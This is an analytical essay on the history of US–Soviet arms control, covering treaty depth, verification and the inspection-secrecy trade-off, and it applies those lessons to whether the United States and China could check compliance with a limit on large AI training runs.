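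| Proxy wars | Vietnam and Laos, still fairly small | Vietnam, where American forces were fighting a Soviet ally | Afghanistan, where Soviet forces were fighting rebels armed by the United States |
| US defence spending as a share of national output | About 9 per cent | About 6.5 per cent | About 6 per cent |
| US warheads | About 28,000 | About 27,000 | About 24,000 |
| Soviet warheads | Roughly 4,000 | Roughly 15,000 | Roughly 40,000 |

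Spending is a poor measure of hostility. The share of American output spent on defence fell between 1963 and 1972 because the economy grew and the United States was withdrawing troops from Vietnam, not because American leaders had stopped seeing the Soviet Union as an enemy. The share was slightly lower in 1987 than in 1972, even after one of the largest peacetime build-ups in American history. Soviet spending is even harder to use because the CIA's estimates were so uncertain. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence.

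The warhead totals are more useful, though they measure competition better than ill feeling. The American stockpile was still growing in 1963, the Soviet stockpile was growing quickly in 1972, and the two arsenals together were only slightly below their peak in 1987. The two sides were still competing when they signed each of the three treaties.

Crises and wars are the clearest evidence of how hostile the two countries were when they signed each treaty. They had come close to nuclear war less than a year before they signed the test ban in August 1963, although by that summer their leaders were exchanging compliments. When they signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty in May 1972, the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and had mined its main port for Soviet supplies. The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, is the hardest to classify. The Soviet army was still in Afghanistan,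 and the United States had recently begun giving the rebels anti-aircraft missiles to use against it. But Gorbachev was relaxing censorship and had released prominent dissidents, and he was popular in much of Western Europe.

Egel and Vaynman count the INF Treaty as a product of tense relations and SALT I as a product of détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s. One could easily reverse those labels by judging relations in the month each agreement was signed instead of over the years it was negotiated.

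### Did the thaw produce the treaties?

Sokov traces the ups and downs of Cold War arms control directly to those of US–Soviet relations. Payne reports that Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, also thought the political relationship influenced arms control much more than the reverse. The dates mostly support this view. The two sides concluded no important agreements during the Berlin crisis of 1961 or in the first half of the 1980s. In 1979 Carter signed SALT II, the successor to the 1972 agreements, but asked the Senate to set it aside after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Very bad relations seem to prevent or at least delay treaties.

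But leaders have some control over how much a conflict damages the rest of a relationship. Sokov argues that Nixon limited the political damage of the Vietnam War to pursue détente. Brezhnev did much the same when he received Nixon after the United States mined Haiphong harbor. Sokov contrasts this with the spring of 2022, when the United States refused to resume arms control working groups because Russia had invaded Ukraine. In his view, the Soviet Union was more involved in Vietnam than NATO was in Ukraine, so the size of the proxy war does not explain why talks continued in one case and stopped in the other. The United States was willing to resume talks in 2023, but by then Russia was refusing.

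Much of the thaw in the summer of 1963 consisted of diplomacy about the test ban treaty, so it cannot independently explain why the treaty happened. Kennedy announced the test ban talks in the speech that did most to improve the mood. The two countries also remained rivals after the treaty. Within two years American combat troops were in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union was rapidly adding missiles.

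The largest improvement in relations in the 1980s came after the INF Treaty. Gorbachev announced in February 1988 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. The treaty may have helped by showing that Gorbachev would keep a bargain, but his reforms probably explain both the treaty and the better relations. Reagan signed the treaty even though he agreed with Gray that mistrust leads countries to arm. Trachtenberg quotes him as saying "we're armed because we mistrust each other".

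By Sokov's count, the two governments negotiated for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years in the three decades after that. If hostility made arms control impossible, they should have negotiated more once the Cold War was over. Gray's defenders can reply that treaties had become unnecessary by then. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) partly supports them, since it describes how many former supporters of binding treaties decided in the 1990s that voluntary measures, and projects to reduce shared nuclear dangers, would work faster. Even so, the steady negotiation before 1991 counts against the paradox's claim that arms control between hostile rivals is impossible.

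The objection that the treaties were signed during thaws therefore supports the race explanation only if US–China relations in 2026 were worse than US–Soviet relations at the three signings. That is especially hard to believe of 1972. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

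### Did the treaties ban anything the two sides wanted?

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, even when nobody threatens to punish them for cheating. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that this may be because governments choose treaties that are easy to keep. They compare this to a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals and finds that they still play about as few wrong notes as orchestras in a district that made no cuts. This wouldn't show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

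Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They explain the shortage of deep treaties with a model in which two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other cuts. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deterring cheating requires a heavier punishment. In their example, a 5 per cent cut holds if a country that cheats loses the benefits of cooperation for two rounds. Even the threat of ending cooperation for ever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The numbers depend on their assumptions, but the argument applies to weapons too, because a rival has much more reason to cheat on a limit that makes it give up something important than on one that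 makes it give up nothing.

Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it roughly from either the situation when the treaty was signed or the trend in the years before. The two methods can give quite different answers.

The 1963 test ban treaty changed where the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons much more than how often they tested them. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) gives yearly figures for comparing the decades before and after the ban.

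| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests above ground or under water in 1962 | 39 | 78 |
| Underground tests in 1962 | 57 | 1 |
| All tests, 1954 to 1963 | 304 | 213 |
| All tests, 1964 to 1973 | 389 | 174 |
| Tests above ground or under water after 1963 | 0 | 0 |

The Soviet Union had to change more than the United States. It had carried out only two underground tests before the treaty, but it carried out nine in 1964. The United States had already moved most of its testing underground, and it tested more often in the decade after the treaty than in the decade before. Together they carried out about 570 tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,177 afterwards. For this reason, Wu, a security scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, says in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that the treaty placed no substantive restrictions on the development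 of American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

That is slightly too strong. Nobody could have tested a bomb like the Soviet 50-megaton one underground, so the treaty closed off further work on the very largest weapons. It was still shallow as a way of slowing the improvement of nuclear weapons. But it was deep as a way of reducing fallout, because both countries had tested heavily in the atmosphere the year before and both stopped completely.

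**Launchers and warheads.** Downs and colleagues find little depth in the 1972 Interim Agreement, because it froze land-based launchers at roughly the existing level and let both sides add missiles on submarines and improve almost all their weapons. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have required real cuts in launchers but still allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who noticed a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and what the two militaries already planned.

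The 1972 freeze looks deeper when compared with the earlier trend instead of the situation at signing. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, and it stopped. But it may have been close to the number it wanted, and it put its effort into submarines and multiple warheads instead. Wu writes that Kissinger made on-site inspection a condition of the American offer to ban multiple warheads because he knew the Soviet Union would refuse.

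The number of Soviet warheads that could reach the United States rose from roughly 2,000 in 1972 to 12,000 in 1990, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race*. Heritage, a conservative think tank that was arguing for missile defences, says that the ABM Treaty encouraged this growth by leaving American missiles exposed. Trachtenberg also stresses that the largest Soviet build-up came after the treaty. The growth counts heavily against the Interim Agreement, but its timing doesn't show that the ABM Treaty caused it. Blaming the treaty is also hard to reconcile with Gray's own argument that the Soviet Union had many reasons to arm besides reacting to the United States. Brown made the same point in 1979 when he said of the Soviets, "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". If so, the ABM Treaty probably did little to speed or slow the Soviet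 build-up.

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, but at first the United States gave up little by signing it, because Congress would not pay for many sites and the technology was poor. Wu notes that the only American site began operating in October 1975 and closed the following February. Even so, De Wolf, writing for the US National Defense University, says most early agreements placed only modest limits on nuclear forces and calls the ABM Treaty the major exception.

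Measuring the ABM Treaty's depth only at its signing misses how it became more demanding as technology improved. After Reagan launched his Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, his officials argued with Congress and Moscow about which tests the treaty allowed. They would have had no reason to argue if the treaty had banned nothing they wanted. No space-based defence was close to deployment, so in the 1980s the treaty mostly limited testing. By 2001 the United States was ready to build defences that the treaty prohibited, and it withdrew so that it could build them.

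**INF missiles.** The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, many of them modern weapons that they had deployed only a few years earlier. That cut looks deep compared with either the situation at signing or the previous trend. Downs and colleagues accept that the treaty went deeper than the others, but they doubt both comparisons because the baselines reflect the behaviour of a political system that no longer exists. They write that nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

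This argument partly relies on hindsight. The Soviet Union survived for four years after the signing, and the two sides had finished destroying the missiles before it collapsed. The argument also doesn't explain the American cuts, since the United States gave up the Pershing II without any change in its own political system. The strongest evidence for it is that Gorbachev announced large cuts in Soviet conventional forces in December 1988 without demanding anything in return. He might eventually have cut some of the SS-20s unilaterally too, but he had refused to do so for two years and insisted that the American missiles go as well.

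The ratings below combine hostility and restraint. They are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could move most of them by one step.

| Agreement | Hostility at signing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | High but falling | High for atmospheric tests, low for weapons development |
| ABM Treaty | Fairly high | Low in the 1970s, higher from 1983 |
| Interim Agreement | Fairly high | Low |
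| INF Treaty | Moderate and falling quickly | High |

The treaty that required the deepest cuts came when relations were improving fastest, which gives Gray's argument some support. The ABM Treaty is the best counterexample. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it during a proxy war, and it began to constrain the United States in the early 1980s, when relations were hostile and, by Gray's argument, the treaty should have been useless.

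### Cheating, withdrawal and the end of New START

One model predicts that the more a treaty demands of governments, the more it will tempt them to cheat. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the great powers negotiated after the First World War, fits this prediction well. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. Japan broke its rules systematically, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

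The best-known Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty was the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which stood deep in Siberia although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders. American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it was working. Some people in Washington wanted to leave the treaty or refuse any new agreement until Moscow dealt with the radar. Reagan did neither, and the two countries negotiated the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, and then dismantled the radar.

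Egel and Vaynman use the Krasnoyarsk case to argue that cheating need not end a treaty or prevent the next one. The case also shows how few choices the United States had. Early treaties contained no penalty short of withdrawal, so it could complain, respond in kind or abandon the whole agreement. Tolerating one unfinished radar carried fairly little risk. A much more serious violation, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, broke a different treaty.

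The ABM Treaty lasted through the invasion of Afghanistan, the war scare and a known violation, but the United States left it about a decade after the Cold War ended, when relations with Moscow were friendly. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 and withdrew the following June. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* explains that his administration considered formal arms control unnecessary, and even dangerous if it kept the United States from getting weapons it might need against future competitors or terrorists. Russia no longer looked like an equal, so Washington saw little reason to limit itself for Russia's sake. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

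The INF Treaty broke down in a more familiar way, after the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, 20 short of the limit. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors couldn't settle the question. The two governments could have taken it to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body the treaty created for disputes. Sokov complains that they relied mainly on occasional meetings and public statements instead, although he doesn't claim the commission would have saved the treaty.

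The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019. Trachtenberg, who served in the Pentagon during part of the dispute, blames Russia's violation. That was the formal reason and a serious one, but China had also built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned for the United States and Russia. Russian leaders had complained since 2007 that their neighbours could have such missiles while Russia could not. As countries outside the treaty armed, its limits put both parties at a greater disadvantage, which gave Russia a reason to cheat and the United States another reason to leave.

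New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides said they were still keeping to the numbers. The limit therefore lasted more than a decade after the friendlier period in which the two governments agreed to it, though by the end neither could check it properly.

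New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump ignored the offer. The two governments agreed in Abu Dhabi that they should start talks soon. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

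Hostility between Washington and Moscow better explains the end of the inspections than the end of the limits, which Russia was willing to extend. The United States objected mainly because the limits did not cover China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" in 2026. China refused to join because it had a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had about 4,000. Russia responded to the American demand for China's inclusion by asking for limits on Britain and France, as the Soviet Union had done in the early 1980s.

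## Which limits did the same rivals fail to agree, and why?

Many proposed US–Soviet limits never reached a signed treaty. Without comparing them with the treaties that were signed, including those that later collapsed, nobody can tell which conditions made a treaty possible and which were present even when the two sides failed to agree.

### How rare is arms control?

Vaynman finds about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly seven a decade, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. She counts any written agreement in which potential enemies restrain their military capabilities or behaviour, including demilitarised zones and even the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany. Agreements in which two evenly matched rivals limit their most important weapons must be considerably rarer.

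This suggests that a new weapon will normally have no binding limit, whoever the rivals are. It isn't strictly a success rate, because nobody knows how often governments considered a limit and gave up, or never proposed one.

In her dissertation, Vaynman tested her theory about political upheaval on agreements from 1816 to 2007. Controlling for other influences, she found that changes of leader and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. As she had predicted, the effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations. These results support her theory more than the INF Treaty alone could, but they are little help in predicting whether an agreement will follow at any particular moment. Leaders change often and agreements are rare, so most changes of leader must occur without one.

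### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to give them up on certain conditions. The United Nations had set up an atomic energy commission that January. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, to help prepare the American position. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied many of the ideas.

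The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that inspectors alone could not police a ban on nuclear weapons. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a government meant to do with its plants. The report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The INF Treaty later made checking easier in much the same way, by banning a whole class of missiles.

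President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch added requirements that violators be punished swiftly and that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Acheson thought these additions would make Soviet acceptance much less likely. Under the version that Baruch presented on 14 June, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the authority was working. The authority would first have to survey uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union.

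Five days later Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months. He offered no international inspectors and would not give up the veto. The Americans wanted the Soviets to open their territory before the United States gave up the bomb, but the Soviets wanted the United States to give it up first, relying only on a promise.

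On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it was never adopted. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days before the vote. The following June the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspection of plants that governments declared, but Western officials thought this far too weak because a government that was cheating was unlikely to declare a secret plant. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

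The Baruch Plan of 1946 faced many obstacles. The United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was working hard to get it. Destroying the bombs would not have made them equal, because the Americans would still have known how to build more. Inspectors would also have seen Soviet mines, factories and secret towns. We can't tell from this case which obstacle was decisive, but it is evidence against the idea that hostility matters most. The two countries had been allies until the previous year, and although they were already quarrelling over Iran and Eastern Europe, relations were arguably better than in May 1972, when they signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement.

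### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention failed in a different way, because governments agreed to a total ban with almost no means of checking compliance. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. His advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that developing effective germ weapons would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

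Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in March 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so seeing anthrax there is not enough to tell whether it is breaking the rules. The convention requires no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

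The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for looking after the Biological Weapons Convention, but it broke the treaty with a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soon after signing, it created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but developed biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

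Satellites could photograph a suspected biological weapons plant but could not show what was growing in its fermenters. Inspectors might have done better, but many countries had secrets they wanted to keep from them. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001, about a decade after the Cold War ended, the United States rejected the result. It argued that the visits would catch few cheats while exposing American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets.

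### When inspection reveals too much

The American objection in 2001 reflects the same transparency–security trade-off that shaped the INF inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why a state wouldn't let its rival inspect.

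They work out the answer with a model in which one state could arm and the other wants to stop it. In each round, the first state can pay a cost *k* for a chance *λ* of getting a new weapon. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, its rival notices the attempt with probability *τ*, which depends on how good the monitoring is. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than under the punishment for cheating. *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. If one ignores a small discount for delay, there is a deal worth keeping when:

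[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating. The table uses invented numbers, with *k* at 1 and *S* at 30, to show how much monitoring different weapons would need. It assumes that satellites alone would detect 25 per cent of failed attempts, and that inspectors could safely raise this to 40 per cent.

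| Chance of success per round | Gain from the weapon | Detection needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 100 | 22 per cent | Deal without inspectors |
| 10 per cent | 130 | 33 per cent | Deal with inspectors |
| 20 per cent | 100 | 54 per cent | No deal |
| 10 per cent | 200 | 59 per cent | No deal |

A weapon that a state can build quickly, or that would greatly change the balance of power, needs closer monitoring. But monitoring can also expose a state's weaknesses. If inspectors learn enough about them, their government may do better by attacking or building countermeasures than by keeping the deal. The inspected state can foresee this and won't let them in. A deal is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating.

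Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Even if one side could quickly build a decisive weapon, with perfect monitoring its rival would know at once and could respond as well as it could have without a treaty. If neither side cheated, the treaty would save both sides money.

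This seriously challenges the version of the race explanation that relies on fear of cheating. However, the challenge holds only if the sole thing at stake is how two rivals divide a fixed prize. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, the model leaves out a technology's civilian value. Between the world wars, for example, governments could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but the cost to their economies would have been absurd.

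### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

A government that keeps inspectors out may have nothing illegal to hide. Coe and Vaynman, in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that a state has a reason to keep inspectors out even when everyone knows it is arming, because openness would help its rival in a conflict. American officials took this kind of refusal by Iraq as evidence of guilt. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors until shortly before the American invasion of 2003.

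Saddam Hussein had good reasons to keep inspectors out of certain places. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also slept in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected his life. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz showing that almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

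The great powers faced a milder version of the problem between the world wars. They limited battleships at Washington in 1922 and at London in 1930 without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and a spy could easily see it in the shipyard. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France wanted inspectors, and Allied officers had already shown in defeated Germany that supervision could work. But Britain refused to let inspectors see its own stocks, which had run dangerously low, and the head of its navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

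Britain was partly afraid that France might learn how weak the British army was and stop believing Britain's promise of help against Germany. France was a friendly country that depended on that promise, so secrecy can hinder agreement even between friends. Rivalry usually makes the problem much worse, because a secret is more dangerous in the hands of someone who might attack. This gives the corrosive version of the race explanation a plausible mechanism, in which rivals want more proof of compliance than friends do but also have more to fear from providing it.

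American officials saw the problem by 1951, when a CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also reveal more about the United States. Coe and Vaynman find similar worries in almost every later negotiation they examine. They think the INF Treaty succeeded because both sides came to see inspections as less dangerous. The Americans gave up the idea of inspecting anywhere at any time. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and that letting foreigners see it would be embarrassing but would hardly change the balance of power.

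This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the severity of the trade-off depends partly on how leaders judge the risk. Soviet factories had much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but the leaders' judgement of the risk had changed. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but governments might still have spent the money without it.

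### Weapons that look like civilian technology

Some technologies cause more trouble for inspectors than others. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to explain why this ruins some agreements but not others. They rate 24 weapon technologies on two scales and split some of them by period, which gives 29 cases.

One scale is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they put it and how fast they can convert it. When the two uses look alike, checking a limit takes much more information. The other scale is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more widely a technology is used, the more chances inspectors have to learn things unrelated to the treaty.

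| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970; satellites before 1970 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production; long-range rockets before 1970 | Biotechnology since 1953; satellites since 1970; drones; cyber weapons |

Missile silos do well on both scales. They are easy to tell apart from civilian launch sites, and long-range missiles have few uses apart from destroying distant targets. Biotechnology does badly on both. Germs are microscopic, and the equipment that grows a vaccine can also grow a weapon, so an inspector might have to visit ordinary drug factories, hospitals and universities. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in what they call the "dead zone", where inspectors need a lot of access and that access reveals too much. They treat the Biological Weapons Convention as an exception that supports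 their argument, because nobody could verify it.

They may have drawn the boundary of the dead zone where it suits their argument. By their own account, chemical and biological weapons are both confined to specialised military units, and both have large civilian industries behind them. Yet they count chemical technology as having few uses, because its military role is narrow, and biotechnology as having many. Governments did agree to inspect chemical plants, in a 1993 convention, so if chemical technology belongs in the dead zone too, agreement is sometimes possible there.

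Space provides better evidence because the military and civilian uses of the same technology became harder to tell apart. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials were confident that they could tell a bomb from a scientific satellite, and the treaty has no provisions for checking satellites in orbit. During the 1970s satellites took on many more jobs, and spacecraft became able to approach each other and dock, which meant that a craft capable of repairing a satellite could also break it. The two governments tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but failed each time. The Soviets kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it wasn't a weapon.

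The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in the same years that they failed to limit weapons in space. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, while talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress, and the third attempt at a ban overlapped with the INF Treaty. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspecting satellites could disclose information and "create an unacceptable risk". But it was also planning defences in space and had other reasons to dislike a ban, so its complaints about verification aren't fully reliable evidence of why it opposed one.

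Vaynman and Volpe also offer their own explanation for why the missile freeze that Johnson proposed in 1964 failed. Soviet space rockets and missiles then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets stood on well-known pads, so the Americans no longer needed inspectors to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the change to better satellites. But the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in missiles in the same few years, so this comparison can't separate the three explanations.

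### Which conditions fit the pattern?

The table compares the main successes with the failures. The ratings are rough, and "parity" refers to the weapon in question rather than the whole arsenal. "Safe to check" means each side could get enough evidence without giving away dangerous secrets.

| Proposed limit | Result | Hostility | Fear of nuclear war | Parity | Safe to check | Shared wish to restrain others |
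|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Failed | Rising | Moderate | No | No | Weak |
| Ban on all nuclear tests, 1963 | Failed | High, falling | High | Roughly | Disputed | Strong |
| Ban on tests above ground and under water, 1963 | Agreed | High, falling | High | Roughly | Yes | Strong |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Failed | Moderate | Moderate | No | No | Weak |
| Ban on multiple warheads, 1970 | Failed | Fairly high | Moderate | No | Probably | Weak |
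| Biological weapons, 1972 | Agreed, then violated | Fairly high | Moderate | Unclear | No | Some |
| Missile defences and launchers, 1972 | Agreed | Fairly high | Moderate | Roughly | Yes | Some |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–79 | Failed | Fairly high | Moderate | No | No | Weak |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Agreed | Moderate, falling | Moderate | No | Yes, with limited inspections | Weak |

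The level of hostility between the two countries poorly explains which limits they agreed on. The missile freeze failed during the thaw that followed the partial test ban of 1963, and the 1972 agreements succeeded during the Vietnam War. Fear doesn't explain the results either, since it was the same in 1963 when the two countries accepted the partial ban but not a ban on all tests. A shared wish to restrain other countries may have helped the partial ban succeed, but the ban on all tests failed even though it would have hampered China more.

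Parity explains these failures better. It seems to matter most for a freeze, which keeps whichever side is behind in second place. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by requiring both sides to eliminate the missiles it covered, but the Baruch Plan shows that eliminating a weapon still leaves the sides unequal if only one of them knows how to build it again.

Whether compliance could be checked safely explains the record best, with two exceptions. The United States could probably have monitored a ban on testing multiple warheads, but the two governments never agreed to one. They did sign the biological weapons convention, although nobody could check compliance. The convention is less of a problem for Coe and Vaynman than it looks, because they count an agreement as a deal only if the state it limits doesn't secretly arm, and by that definition the convention was never a deal.

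The warheads are harder for them to explain. They argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so wanting an advantage shouldn't by itself prevent a limit. But the United States didn't want to bargain away its new warheads, and it began deploying them in 1970, during the talks. By contrast, Nixon had given up germ weapons more than two years before he signed any agreement on them. Agreement therefore seems to depend on how much a government wants to keep a weapon, as well as on whether anyone can check a limit on it. In both cases, the United States had shown what it wanted before the outcome was known. Without such evidence, it is easy to abuse this explanation by deciding after every failure that somebody must have wanted the weapon badly.

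## Could the United States and China have checked compliance with an AI limit?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed mostly to limits they could check without revealing dangerous secrets. If the United States and China had no safe way to check a limit on AI in 2026, that could explain the lack of a treaty at least as well as their rivalry does. Companies train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. These are much easier to see than the software itself, which satellites can't photograph.

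### A rule about large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a rule that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute, and to allow monitoring of it. This limit would be binding but mild, because each country could train models as large as it liked as long as the other knew. Checking a ceiling on training compute would require much the same evidence, so if the two governments could not check Daley's rule, they could not check a ceiling either.

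Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines national laws that would require AI laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found discrepancies. He assumes, but does not claim to show, that each government wants early warning of the other's progress.

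| Task | What someone has to observe | Main means | What else this can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate data centres | Buildings, power supply, cooling equipment | Satellites, permits, declarations | How fast a country is building, and where its power supply is weak |
| Count chips | Their number, type and location | Inspections, serial numbers, timed signals | How much computing power a country could mobilise |
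| Check workloads | What the chips calculated, and for how long | Chip records, sensors, repeated calculations | Training methods, finished models, military work |
| Find undeclared sites | Chips and buildings missing from the declarations | Satellites, sales records, electricity data, informants | Unrelated factories and military sites |

Locating data centres is the part of checking compliance that most resembles counting missile silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts recognise large data centres by their cooling towers, electrical substations and rows of backup generators. The research organisation Epoch AI used the visible cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis to estimate that the site could use 200 to 500 megawatts (MW). The published figure was 300 MW. Aerial photographs also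 showed 35 gas turbines there when the company had permits for 15.

Satellite images can't show the chips inside a building or who is using them. AI companies often rent computing power from other firms, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that these arrangements are sometimes secret.

**Counting chips.** Inspectors can check the serial numbers in a data centre against a declared list, but a determined cheat can fool them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men set up dummy servers with fake labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines that had already gone illegally to China, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.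 Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work.

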